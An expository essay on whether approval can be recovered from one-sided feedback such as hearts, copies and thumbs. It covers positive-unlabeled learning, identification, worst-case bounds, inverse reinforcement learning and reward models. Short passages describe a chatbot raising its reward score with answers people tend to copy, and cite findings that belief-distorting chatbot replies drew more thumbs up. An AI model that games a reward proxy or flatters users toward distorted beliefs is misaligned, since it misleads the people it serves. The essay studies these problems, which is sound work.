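# Separating approval from the propensity to react using behavioral data alone

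## What do reactions record, and what do they leave out?

When a user asks a chatbot a question, likes the answer and closes the window, the company's log records an answer and no reaction. The log would be the same if the user had found the answer useless and given up. Chatbots, shops, video sites and social networks collect enormous numbers of clicks, hearts, thumbs and copied passages, and their operators use them to work out what people like. But people who like something often don't react, and how often they do depends on who they are, how busy they are and what they are looking at. A count of reactions therefore depends on both how many people approved and how readily those people react.

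A patient's medical file lists diagnosed diseases but seldom the ones the patient does not have, so a file with no mention of diabetes may belong to someone without diabetes or to a diabetic who never saw a doctor. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020) uses this example to introduce positive-unlabeled (PU) learning, which trains classifiers on some known positives and a remainder that mixes positives with negatives. A log of hearts has the same structure, because the items a person did not heart may include some they approved of and some they did not.

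Silence is by far the most common entry in such logs. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied a coding assistant that Google's own developers use, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for each response. Over nine weeks, 372 developers produced about 36,000 turns of conversation and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. Nam and colleagues attribute this to developers having little motivation to interrupt their work. Written praise is scarce too. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Praise or satisfaction made up 1.25% of the messages, while 26.51% tried the same request again and included some feedback. A user who got what they wanted had little reason to write again, so the small share of praise doesn't show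 that satisfaction is rare.

### The product formula

An item x could be a chatbot's answer, a photo or a product. Its approval, a(x), is the probability that a person favors x on the measure of interest, whether or not they show it. The propensity to react, e(x), is the probability that a person who approves of x performs the recorded action, such as tapping a heart. The reaction rate, s(x), is the observed share of showings of x that led to the action. The log contains only s(x).

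The law of total probability connects the three. It splits the chance of an event across cases that cover every possibility, and here the cases are that the person approves or does not:

P(reacts) = P(reacts, given approval) × a(x) + P(reacts, given no approval) × (1 − a(x))

The first conditional probability on the right is e(x), by definition. If nobody who disapproves reacts positively, the second is zero and its whole term drops out. Over many showings the observed share settles at P(reacts), which leaves

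s(x) = a(x)e(x).

If 60% of people like an answer and one in ten of those taps the heart, 6% of showings draw a heart.

PU researchers define their data so that disapprovers never react. In Bekker and Davis's definition, a labeled example is positive with probability one. With real people this is an approximation, because someone may copy an answer to show a friend how bad it is, or hit the heart by accident. Such reactions matter most for unpopular items, which have more disapprovers. Suppose 20% of people approve of an item and 10% of those approvers react, while 2% of the disapprovers also react. Every hundred showings then produce 2 reactions from approvers and 1.6 from disapprovers, so 44% of the reactions come from people who did not like the item.

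The same product appears in research on recommender systems, the software that chooses which films or other items to show. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues, 2019) models a click as exposure times relevance. The user clicks if they noticed the item and it suited them, and the system observes neither condition directly. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to chatbots, with copying as the recorded action. It sorts users into four groups by whether they liked the answer and whether they were disposed to act. The log records a copy only when both conditions hold. The other three groups look identical in the log, including the users who liked the answer but were not disposed to copy it.

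Both papers define the disposition to act for everyone, including people who dislike the item. Multiplying the two probabilities therefore requires assuming that liking and acting are independent given the item (and, for Saito and colleagues, the user). Bekker and Davis define e(x) among approvers only, which makes that assumption unnecessary. The formula then follows from the definition of conditional probability and the premise about disapprovers.

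It also means that e(x) is an average over a varied group of approvers, and many factors other than the item can change it. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) reviewed the feedback tools of 32 generative-AI products and found that many were hard to discover or used unclear terms. Moving a hidden button into plain view raises e(x), and therefore s(x), without changing anyone's opinion of the answers.

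### Hearts, thumbs and forced choices

The product formula describes one-sided feedback, where the record shows either a positive reaction or no reaction. For example, people can put a heart on a friend's holiday photo, but they have no button to say it's dull. So people who find it dull scroll past, as do most of those who like it.

Two-sided feedback adds a negative action, such as the thumbs down beside a chatbot's answer. Each showing can then get a positive reaction, a negative reaction or no reaction. This also adds a second unknown, the chance that a person who disapproves will report it, which may not equal e(x). Nam and colleagues also scored the tone of what developers typed to the coding assistant, and found about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive. One explanation they offer is that a complaint can get the user a better answer, while a compliment usually gets them nothing. *User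 Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports a similar imbalance in WildChat and another set of chatbot logs, LMSYS, where negative feedback is frequent in later messages and positive feedback is rare.

In a forced choice, a person must pick one of the options. An optician runs one by asking which of two lenses makes the letters look sharper, and AI companies do much the same when they pay people to compare two answers to one prompt. If people really do have to answer, no one is left out for staying silent, but the record holds only a comparison. A patient who picks one lens may still see badly through both. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the same point about AI training data, where the chosen answer is better than the alternatives shown but every answer on offer may have been wrong.

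Many papers instead divide feedback into explicit feedback, such as ratings, and implicit feedback, such as clicks and copies, which services collect without asking anyone for an opinion. This division affects how much effort it takes to collect feedback, but it matters less here. A heart deliberately expresses an opinion and a copy does not, but both produce a one-sided record in which the lack of a response is ambiguous in the same way.

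### Why a longer record may not help

A record of reactions can be too short to estimate the reaction rate precisely. If 60 of 1,000 showings drew a heart, the estimated rate is 6%, with a standard error of about 0.75 percentage points. More data reduces this imprecision, and after 100,000 showings the standard error is below 0.1 points.

Identification is a separate problem. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observable data fixes it uniquely, so that unlimited data would reveal it. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces the formal distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 asked what would still be unknown if we knew the full probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample can provide. Under the test Lewbel (2018) gives in *The Identification Zoo*, different values of the quantity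 must imply different distributions of the observable data. If two values imply the same distribution, no estimator can be counted on to converge to the true one, so identification comes before the choice of a statistical method.

Manski's standard example is missing answers. Suppose a town asks a random sample of residents whether they like a new park, and 40% never reply. Approval in the whole town equals 0.6 times approval among those who reply plus 0.4 times approval among those who do not. A survey a hundred times larger would measure approval among those who reply very precisely, but would still leave approval among the other 40% unknown. The town needs either data on the people who didn't reply, for instance from visiting some of them, or an assumption about them.

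A log of hearts leaves out more than the town's record does. Some residents who dislike the park will have said so, whereas one-sided feedback records no disapproval at all. Bekker and Davis note that whether a label is missing must therefore depend on what the label would have been. Statisticians call data missing not at random when this dependence remains even after accounting for everything observed. A reaction rate of 6% could come from an item that most people like but few react to, or from one that few people like but most of those who do react to it, so s(x) alone does not identify a(x).

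Assumptions have to fill in what the reaction data leave out, but the stronger they are, the less credible the inference becomes. Manski calls this the law of decreasing credibility. It is therefore better to try to infer no more than one needs.

### The level, the ranking and the single person

People who want to recover approval from reactions may need different information. A company deciding whether to scrap a feature needs the level of approval, a(x), because 30% and 80% call for different decisions. A company choosing which of two answers to show needs only their ranking. A company that tailors its service to each user needs to know whether that user liked a particular item.

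Some invented figures illustrate how much these targets differ. They are based on an observation by Wang and colleagues that users often copy good answers to factual questions but seldom copy anything from open-ended conversation, however much they enjoyed it.

| | Approval a(x) | Propensity e(x) | Reaction rate s(x) | Approval among the silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answer | 50% | 20% | 10% | 44% |
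| Conversational reply | 80% | 5% | 4% | 79% |

The reaction rates put the two items in the wrong order. In general, item 1 draws more reactions than item 2 exactly when a(x₁)/a(x₂) is greater than e(x₂)/e(x₁). Here the conversational reply is 1.6 times as popular, but people who like the factual answer are four times as likely to copy it, so the factual answer gets copied more.

The ranking is correct if e(x) is the same for every item. PU researchers call this assumption "selected completely at random" (SCAR), or, more plainly, constant propensity. If e(x) = c for every item, then s(x) is a(x) multiplied by c, so sorting items by reactions also sorts them by approval, even when c is unknown. The order is also preserved under a weaker condition that Bekker and Davis describe, in which the propensity may vary so long as it rises with approval, but the table satisfies neither condition.

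The level of approval is harder to get. Even if propensity is constant, one must know c to divide by it. If propensities differ between items, one must know e(x) for each item whose level is in question.

For the single person, even perfect knowledge of a(x) and e(x) leaves uncertainty. A person who reacted approved, if the premise about disapprovers holds. For a person who stayed silent, Bayes' rule gives the probability of approval as

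a(x)(1 − e(x)) / (1 − a(x)e(x)),

which is how the last column of the table comes about. When approvers rarely react, silence is almost no evidence: 80% of all users liked the conversational reply, and so did 79% of the silent ones. Going further takes information about the individual, such as their past behavior, along with some assumption about how that information bears on liking and on reacting.

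### From reactions to training

This matters to AI developers because they use feedback to train their systems. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first fit a reward model, which gives each answer to a prompt a score meant to predict how much people would favor it. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher, often with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. If developers fit the reward model to raw copies and count every silence as a dislike, it learns to predict s(x). The chatbot can then raise its score by giving answers that people like more, or by giving the kind of answer that people tend to copy.

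### Approval of what, and when?

So far "approval" has meant whatever the measure of interest happens to be, but it needs a definition before we can ask whether it is recoverable. It is hard to choose between approval in the moment and approval on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the difference with a party guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. The paper's model of online platforms treats the reflective preference as the person's actual one. It shows that a platform that aims only to please its users can still make them worse off by inferring what they want from what they do.

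There is some evidence of such a split among chatbot users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when the transcript showed that a user's judgments or actions had actually been distorted, often with expressions of regret. It was still above average when users had adopted false beliefs, apparently without noticing. The analysis covers only rated conversations, so differences in who rates could explain part of the pattern.

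The definition of approval also affects whether s(x) = a(x)e(x) holds. A user might tap thumbs up today and regret the advice next week. If a(x) means approval in the moment, that tap is an ordinary reaction from an approver. If a(x) means approval on reflection, the tap came from a disapprover, so the term that the premise set to zero is no longer zero. The formula then fails, and there is no product to split.

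## Can approval be recovered from reactions with no assumptions?

Approval cannot be recovered from reactions without further assumptions. Even if we have settled what approval means, disapprovers never react, and the log is long enough that we know every item's reaction rate s(x) exactly, many different approval levels and rankings of the items would fit the log perfectly.

### The proof

For any positive function e(x) that lies between s(x) and 1 for every item, we can define a(x) = s(x)/e(x). This ratio is at most 1 because e(x) is at least s(x), and it is at least s(x) because e(x) is at most 1. So a(x) is a valid probability, and multiplying it by e(x) gives s(x).

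Each showing of item x produces a reaction with probability s(x) and silence otherwise. Different pairs of approval and propensity functions with the same product therefore imply the same distribution of data, so approval fails Lewbel's test for identification. Recording more about each showing, such as the user's age or the time of day, doesn't help, because x can stand for the item together with all those details and the same proof applies.

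The data don't determine how items rank by approval, either. If two items both draw reactions less than 100% of the time, the data are consistent with 100% approval for the item with fewer reactions and approval equal to the reaction rate for the other. The item with fewer hearts would then be the more popular one.

PU researchers treat this as a starting point. Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023), in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*, call separating the two factors "clearly impossible in general". Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, agree that it cannot be done if any item can have any propensity. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) traces the problem to the likelihood, which measures how well a candidate explanation fits the data. The two probabilities enter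 the likelihood only as a product, so raising one and lowering the other in proportion leaves the fit unchanged.

### Answers and farewells

Suppose a chatbot sends factual answers and farewells equally often, and users react with a heart to 0.1% of the answers and 0.2% of the farewells. At least three explanations fit these invented figures exactly.

| Explanation | Approval of answers | Approval of farewells | Propensity for answers | Propensity for farewells |
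|---|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer farewells | 40% | 80% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| People like both equally | 60% | 60% | about 0.167% | about 0.333% |
| People prefer answers | 80% | 40% | 0.125% | 0.5% |

Every row predicts about 1,000 hearts for answers and 2,000 for farewells after a million showings of each, with the same random scatter. Each row is also plausible. People may find the farewells charming, or they may heart a goodbye out of politeness but leave to use a helpful answer without reacting to it.

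Average approval is 60% in every row, so learning that average from a survey would not determine the ranking. The log doesn't determine the average either, because approval of 10% and 20%, with a propensity of 1% for both, fits the data just as well.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof that applies here. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same distribution of records but call for different choices. A method that uses only the record will pick each choice with the same probability in both worlds. The probabilities of the two choices add up to at most one, so in at least one of the worlds the method is right no more than half the time. In the worst case, then, no analysis of the hearts can do better than a coin flip at deciding whether people prefer answers or farewells.

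More data can't confirm a hunch about which explanation is right, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of their likelihoods, and here that ratio is exactly one. If you start out thinking that "people prefer answers" is twice as likely as "people prefer farewells", you'll still think so after a billion hearts. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes the same point about rival theories of a person's preferences that predict identical behavior. You can still get a definite answer from a prior, but the data won't have contributed to it.

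### Worst-case bounds

Everyone who left a heart approved, so a(x) is at least s(x). Everyone who stayed silent might also have approved, so a(x) could be as high as 1. The proof above shows that every value in between fits the data, so no method can narrow this range without an assumption.

For the chatbot, approval of answers lies between 0.1% and 100%, and approval of farewells between 0.2% and 100%. Approval of farewells could therefore be anywhere from 99.8 percentage points lower to 99.9 points higher than approval of answers.

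Even the lower bound depends on assuming that disapprovers never react. If approvers and disapprovers might both tap the heart at the rate s(x), any level of approval from 0% to 100% fits the observed reactions. Economists find a similar contrast in surveys where some people answer falsely. *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (2024) derives bounds on the true share of "yes" cases that are consistently tighter when only one group misreports than when both groups may.

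Limits on the propensity narrow the range further. If at most 1% of approvers tap the heart, then at least 10% of people approve of the answers and at least 20% approve of the farewells. If at least 0.2% of approvers tap it, then at most 50% of people approve of the answers. Without any such limit, we can learn little. *Changes-in-Changes for Ordered Choice Models with Underreporting* (2024), which estimates the effects of treatments on outcomes that people underreport, finds that its bounds become uninformative when underreporting can be arbitrarily severe.

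Farewells drew twice as many hearts as answers, so people prefer farewells if and only if those who approve of farewells are less than twice as likely to react as those who approve of answers. A developer who could justify assuming this would know that people prefer farewells, even without knowing how likely either group is to react.

### When people can also report disapproval

Thumbs up and thumbs down give a tighter range if people report truthfully. Let p₊ be the share of showings that draw a thumbs up and p₋ the share that draw a thumbs down. Approval is at least p₊, its value if every silent person disapproved, and at most 1 − p₋, its value if every silent person approved. These are Manski's worst-case bounds, and the distance between them is the share of people who stayed silent.

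In the town that surveyed its residents about a park, 60% replied. If 70% of those who replied liked the park, approval in the whole town lies between 42% and 82%. That range is wide, but it rules out approval near 0% or 100%. The developers in Nam and colleagues' study rated only 0.6% of the coding assistant's turns, so the bounds on approval there are 99.4 percentage points apart, regardless of how many ratings were positive.

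Election polls illustrate the effect of accounting for people who don't respond. Dominitz and Manski (2024) reanalyzed a New York Times/Siena College poll of the 2024 US presidential race in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*. The pollsters had called more than 113,000 voters and reached 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% favored Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points.

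That margin covers only random sampling error. Dominitz and Manski computed a total margin of error, the square root of the largest possible mean squared error, which also accounts for what non-respondents might think. If we assume nothing about their views, the poll's estimate becomes 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. Even with an unlimited number of respondents, the margin would still be 49.3 points if the response rate stayed the same.

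Pollsters usually try to correct for nonresponse by weighting their respondents to match the population on traits such as age, sex and education. This assumes that within each group, the people who didn't answer think like those who did. Dominitz and Manski show that without some knowledge of what nonrespondents think, weighting does not narrow the bounds.

Modest assumptions narrow the margin considerably. If Trump's support among non-respondents lies between 30% and 70%, the total margin falls to 19.7 points. Another possible assumption is that supporters of the trailing candidate, Joe Biden, were less willing to answer, so that Trump's support was up to 10 points lower among non-respondents than among respondents. The estimate for Trump is then 49.5%, with a total margin of 5.1 points. That margin is small enough to look useful, but the assumption also moves the estimate from a Trump lead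 to a near tie with Biden slightly ahead.

Worst-case bounds show how much any narrower estimate depends on assumptions about people who didn't react. They don't predict the likely error. Polls with tiny response rates, for example, miss election results by far less than 49 points. We know this because votes are counted afterwards, so we can see how far respondents differed from everyone else. There is no similar count of the people who silently liked a chatbot's farewells, so we can't check estimates based on reactions in the same way.

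Forcing everyone to choose eliminates non-responses but leaves a related problem. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models a person who compares two AI answers with limited attention. In that model, the log-odds of choosing one answer equal η + βΔ, where Δ is how much better that answer really is, β is how well the person can detect the difference, and η is a default tendency, such as a habit of picking whichever answer comes first. An even split of votes could mean that the answers are equally good or one has a serious flaw that few people notice. If defaults can take any value, any set of true scores fits the votes. If there are no defaults, the majority picks the better answer, but the votes don't show how much better it is, because they depend only on the product βΔ.

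### Splitting behavior into goals and a decision procedure

The problem extends beyond buttons. People's behavior depends on their habits, biases and mistakes as well as their goals, and an observer sees only the behavior. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behavior, usually assume that people choose the best action, perhaps with random errors. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what can be inferred without assuming anything about how rational people are.

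Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person's behavior by a policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. A reward function R represents the person's goals by scoring each possible action in each situation. A planner p is a function that turns goals into behavior, so it contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows π perfectly, including for situations that never arise, so further observation could add nothing.

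Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof is as short as the one for hearts, because a planner that outputs π whatever the reward function is will always fit. Hearts at least gave us a lower bound on approval, because we assumed that people who disapprove don't tap them. Armstrong and Mindermann make no comparable assumption, so behavior can't rule out any reward function.

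This goes beyond a known ambiguity. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that many reward functions can account for the same behavior even when people are rational. Observing a rational person in enough different environments can remove much of that ambiguity. It can't when the person's irrationality is also unknown, because a strange enough planner will fit whatever they do in each new environment.

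### Why not choose the simplest explanation?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists tend to do, doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. The sensible explanation is that she wanted to be on time and underestimated the work. But we could also suppose that she has no goals and just acts as she does. Perhaps her goal was to do exactly what she did, including missing the deadline, and she pursued it flawlessly. Or perhaps she wanted to avoid everything she did, and she always acts in the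 way that least serves her goals.

Each of these absurd explanations adds only a line or two of code to a description of her behavior. No explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of her behavior, because running its planner on its goals produces that behavior. So the absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible.

Another explanation reverses all the goals in the sensible one and pairs them with a planner that reverses them back before acting. It produces the same behavior, and its program is only a few characters longer, so simplicity barely distinguishes a person's goals from their exact opposite. Both results require a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that similar results hold if we also penalize slow programs.

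They conjecture, but have not proved, that the sensible explanation is substantially more complex than the absurd ones. They argue for this partly on the grounds that a sensible account of human bias would need a lot of detail. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for goods, and an account would have to explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgments of what is rational differ between cultures and even within one person, and that long efforts to find a simple formula have failed.

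This is the weakest part of the argument. It shows that the sensible explanation is complicated, but human behavior is complicated too. If people have goals and procedures for pursuing them, writing those down might be the shortest way to describe what people do. The absurd explanations would be slightly longer, since each has to include a description of the whole behavior. Physics also has absurd theories, such as a law that lists everything that ever happens, and few physicists worry about them.

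The objection succeeds against the conjecture, but an advantage of a few characters is still a weak basis for deciding what somebody wants, and more data won't increase that advantage. The choice between two equivalent explanations makes no difference for predicting behavior, but it matters enormously for helping someone, because one explanation may give their goals and the other the reverse.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work for the chatbot either. "People prefer farewells" requires three numbers (two approvals and a shared propensity). "People like both equally" also requires three (a shared approval and two propensities). Counting numbers therefore can't decide between these two, and it penalizes "people prefer answers", which requires four, even though nothing about users makes that explanation less likely to be true.

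### Living with the theorem

People often infer what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share what they call normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply: beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. With such assumptions, inference from behavior can be very useful. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that inferred travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

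How much we can recover depends on what we assume. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone who is still learning to act well. If we assume only that their average shortfall from the best choice approaches zero over time, we can learn only their preferred action in each situation. If we assume that they choose better actions with predictably higher probability, we can also estimate how they value the alternatives, with a guaranteed limit on the error.

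Shah and colleagues tried to assume as little as possible. They simulated agents with biases such as shortsightedness and overconfidence, and trained a neural network to learn each agent's planner instead of specifying the bias in advance. Assuming that an agent plans the same way in similar tasks was not enough, because an agent that maximizes a reward behaves the same as one that minimizes the opposite reward. So they added either the assumption that the agent was close to optimal or a set of tasks in which they already knew its goals. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network's inaccuracies outweighed this gain.

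Their use of tasks with known goals has a direct counterpart for hearts. If we knew from a survey that 80% of people approve of the chatbot's answers, we could divide the reaction rate of 0.1% by 80% and get a propensity of 0.125% for answers. To estimate approval of farewells, we would still have to assume how the propensity to react to farewells relates to the propensity to react to answers.

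## Is it enough to know how many people approve overall?

Knowing how many people approve overall is enough only if those who approve of one item are as likely to react as those who approve of any other. Positive-unlabeled researchers call the overall figure the class prior, which is the share of all items shown that the person approved of, whether or not they reacted. The class prior was 60% in all three explanations of the chatbot's hearts, so we can't use it alone to determine whether people prefer answers or farewells.

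### Dividing by a constant

Elkan and Noto (2008) set out the standard method in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. They wanted to find the proteins missing from a specialized database on signaling across cell membranes. Biologists had listed many proteins that belonged in it, but nobody keeps a list of proteins that don't. Elkan and Noto assumed that every protein that belonged was equally likely to be in the database already, which is the constant-propensity assumption, or SCAR.

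If everyone who approves of an item reacts with the same probability c, then s(x) = c × a(x), and so

a(x) = s(x)/c.

If people who approve of an item react with the same probability c whatever the item, reaction rates rank the items correctly by approval even when c is unknown, but calculating the level of approval requires c. Averaged over all showings, the reaction rate equals c times the class prior, which is the overall approval rate, so anyone who knows either c or the class prior can work out the other.

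The chatbot's answers received hearts 0.1% of the time and its farewells 0.2%, for an overall rate of 0.15%. If the class prior is 60%, c is 0.15% divided by 60%, or 0.25%. Approval is then 0.1/0.25 = 40% for answers and 0.2/0.25 = 80% for farewells.

The calculation uses two pieces of information, and they do different jobs.

| What we know besides the hearts | Approval of answers | Approval of farewells | Is the ranking settled? |
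|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% to 100% | 0.2% to 100% | No |
| The class prior is 60% | 20% to 100% | 20% to 100% | No |
| The propensity is constant | 0.1% to 50% | Twice that of answers | Yes |
| Both | 40% | 80% | Yes |

The class prior means the two approval rates must average 60%, so neither can be below 20%, but either could be the higher one. Someone who only wants to know which item people prefer doesn't need the class prior if propensity is constant, and can't get the answer from it alone if propensity varies.

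### Estimating c from the hearts

A company could survey its users to measure the class prior. Elkan and Noto proposed estimating c from the log instead. They train a model to predict each item's reaction rate, then average its predictions over the items that drew a reaction. In a simulation with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, they labeled 20% of the positives, so the true c was 0.2. Averaging over 20 labeled points gave an estimate of 0.1928.

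The method fails for the chatbot. Suppose the propensity is constant at 0.25%. After a million showings of each kind, answers have 1,000 hearts and a predicted rate of 0.1%, while farewells have 2,000 hearts and a predicted rate of 0.2%. The average predicted rate over all 3,000 hearts is about 0.167%. Dividing each predicted rate by that average gives 60% approval for answers and an impossible 120% for farewells.

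The estimate is too low because each predicted rate equals c × a(x), so the average over the hearts is c times the average approval of the items that drew them. A third of the hearts went to answers, with 40% approval, and two thirds to farewells, with 80%, so the average approval is 66.7% and the estimate is two thirds of the true c. The estimate would be correct only if that average were 100%, meaning that everyone approves of any item that anyone approves of.

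Elkan and Noto's proof assumes this condition without stating it. One line sets the probability of approval to 1 for every item that drew a reaction. The person who reacted did approve, but a(x) is the approval rate among everyone who saw that kind of item, and many of them may not have approved. Dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data*, identify this step and conclude that the method underestimates c, and so overestimates approval, whenever the classes overlap. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* repeats the mistake when it justifies the average on the grounds that constant propensity makes the labeled cases representative of all positives. The labeled cases are then representative, but the average over them is still c times their items' average approval, rather than c.

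The errors can be large in practice. In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, Bekker and Davis (2018) compared nine ways of estimating the class prior on datasets with constant propensity. Elkan and Noto's averaging method was off by a mean of 27 percentage points, and the best method, Bekker and Davis's own, was off by 8.

### What would have to be true of chatbot answers

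Even if everyone who approves is equally likely to react, the reactions alone don't identify the share of people who approve (the class prior). Bekker and Davis's survey lists the extra assumptions researchers use to identify it, from strongest to weakest.

The strongest assumption is that the classes don't overlap. For a chatbot, this means two people who receive the same kind of answer never disagree about it. If everyone or no one approves of each kind of item, and we also assume that all approvers react at the same rate c, then every reaction rate in the log must be either c or zero. The answers and farewells have two different rates above zero, so at least one of the two assumptions is false. A company could make overlap less common by recording more about each showing, such as whether the user had asked for a short answer, but people with identical records would still sometimes disagree.

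A weaker assumption is that there is a recognizable kind of item that everyone approves of, in which case the reaction rate for that kind is c. Bekker and Davis's 2018 paper gives the example of classifying web pages as commercial or not, where any page with a "buy" button is certainly commercial. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot might be code that passes all the user's tests, though a user could still dislike code that works.

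Elkan and Noto also give an estimator that fits this assumption. It is the highest predicted reaction rate, but they preferred the average because a maximum depends on a single prediction and is therefore noisier. A later method, TIcE, reduces the noise by searching for groups of items with a high share of reactions.

For the chatbot, the highest rate is 0.2%. Using it as c gives 50% approval for answers, 100% for farewells and a class prior of 75%. If true approval is 40% for answers and 80% for farewells, each estimate is too high by a quarter of its true value, because this choice of c assumes that everyone approves of farewells. The error shrinks as approval of the most popular kind of item approaches 100%, and at 95% the estimates would be only about 5% too high.

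Varying propensity to react is a worse problem. These methods pick the item with the highest reaction rate as the supposedly universal favorite, but it may only be the kind of item that people react to most readily, such as a farewell.

The weakest assumption on the list is irreducibility, which requires that the mix of items people disapprove of doesn't contain the mix they approve of as a component. Suppose again that 40% approve of answers and 80% of farewells. The approved items are then one-third answers and two-thirds farewells, and the disapproved items are three-quarters answers and one-quarter farewells. Irreducibility fails because the disapproved mix can be made from three-eighths approved mix and five-eighths answers. A method that relies on irreducibility would again put the class prior at 75%.

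Irreducibility means that some items have approval rates arbitrarily close to 100%, even if none reaches it. This might be true of a chatbot if more and more people approve of its answers as the questions get simpler. When there are only two kinds of item, irreducibility means that everyone approves of one of them. Bekker and Davis note in their survey that irreducibility alone doesn't guarantee convergence with any finite amount of data, so practical methods assume something stronger.

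Methods that tolerate some overlap between positives and negatives can still fail when the overlap is large. In a simulation in *Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2016), the positives shared either a quarter or three-quarters of their range with the negatives. A method that assumes no overlap overestimated the class prior in both cases. A modified method, designed to cope with overlap, overestimated it only when the overlap was three-quarters.

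The errors go in the same direction because, as Bekker and colleagues point out, all these assumptions attribute as much of the silence as possible to low propensity instead of low approval. The resulting estimate is the highest level of approval compatible with constant propensity. A company that uses one of these methods should treat the estimate as a ceiling, unless it has independent reason to think that nearly everyone likes its best answers.

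### Training a model on hearts and silence

Besides a summary of approval for old answers, developers usually want a model that predicts approval of new ones. If they know the class prior and the propensity is constant, they can train that model on hearts and silence almost as if they had complete data.

Let g(x) be the model's prediction for item x. Let L⁺ be the loss, or penalty, for that prediction if the person approved, and L⁻ the loss if they didn't. Write π for the class prior. With complete data, developers would minimize the risk, which is the average loss:

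R(g) = π E₊[L⁺(g(x))] + (1 − π) E₋[L⁻(g(x))].

Here E₊ is the average over approved showings and E₋ the average over disapproved ones. The log doesn't mark any showing as disapproved. But all showings together consist of the approved and the disapproved, so we can get the disapproved part by subtracting the approved part from the whole:

R(g) = π E₊[L⁺(g(x))] + E[L⁻(g(x))] − π E₊[L⁻(g(x))].

E is the average over all showings, and the log contains all of them. When propensity is constant, the showings that received hearts are a random sample of the approved ones, so they can be used to estimate both E₊ terms. The resulting estimate is called the unbiased PU risk because its average over many possible logs equals the true risk.

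We can also read the formula as a count in which each heart adds 1/c approvals and 1 − 1/c disapprovals, and each silence adds one disapproval. With c at 0.25%, each heart adds 400 approvals and subtracts 399 disapprovals. A million answers drew 1,000 hearts, which add 400,000 approvals and subtract 399,000 disapprovals from the 999,000 that the silences add. That leaves 600,000 disapprovals, so approval is 40%, as before.

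Negative weights make the risk estimate unreliable when the model is flexible enough to memorize its training data. The model can learn to predict near-certain approval for exactly the showings that drew hearts and disapproval for everything else. L⁻ is then very large on the hearted showings, and because the formula subtracts it, the estimated risk can fall far below zero. A real average loss can't be negative, so the estimate is falling without the model getting better at predicting what people like.

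Kiryo and colleagues introduced a non-negative correction in 2017, which *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* describes as a way to stabilize training. The last two terms of the unbiased risk together estimate the loss on disapproved showings, so the correction doesn't let them go below zero:

R̃(g) = π Ê₊[L⁺(g(x))] + max{0, Ê[L⁻(g(x))] − π Ê₊[L⁻(g(x))]}.

The hats mark averages computed from the log. The corrected risk is no longer exactly unbiased, but the model can't lower it without limit by memorizing hearts.

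The correction deals with a shortage of data but doesn't change the assumptions. Suppose people approve of 80% of answers and 40% of farewells, but are four times as likely to react to a farewell they like as to an answer they like. A developer who enters the correct class prior of 60% will still get a model that predicts 40% approval for answers and 80% for farewells, and more data will make those predictions more precise without correcting them.

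### When propensity varies with the item

Bekker and colleagues proposed replacing the assumption of constant propensity with one they call "selected at random" (SAR). The propensity may vary with anything the log records about a showing, such as the type of answer or the user's device. Given those features, it must not depend on how likely the item is to win approval. The name comes from research on missing data but is a little misleading here, because disapprovers still never react.

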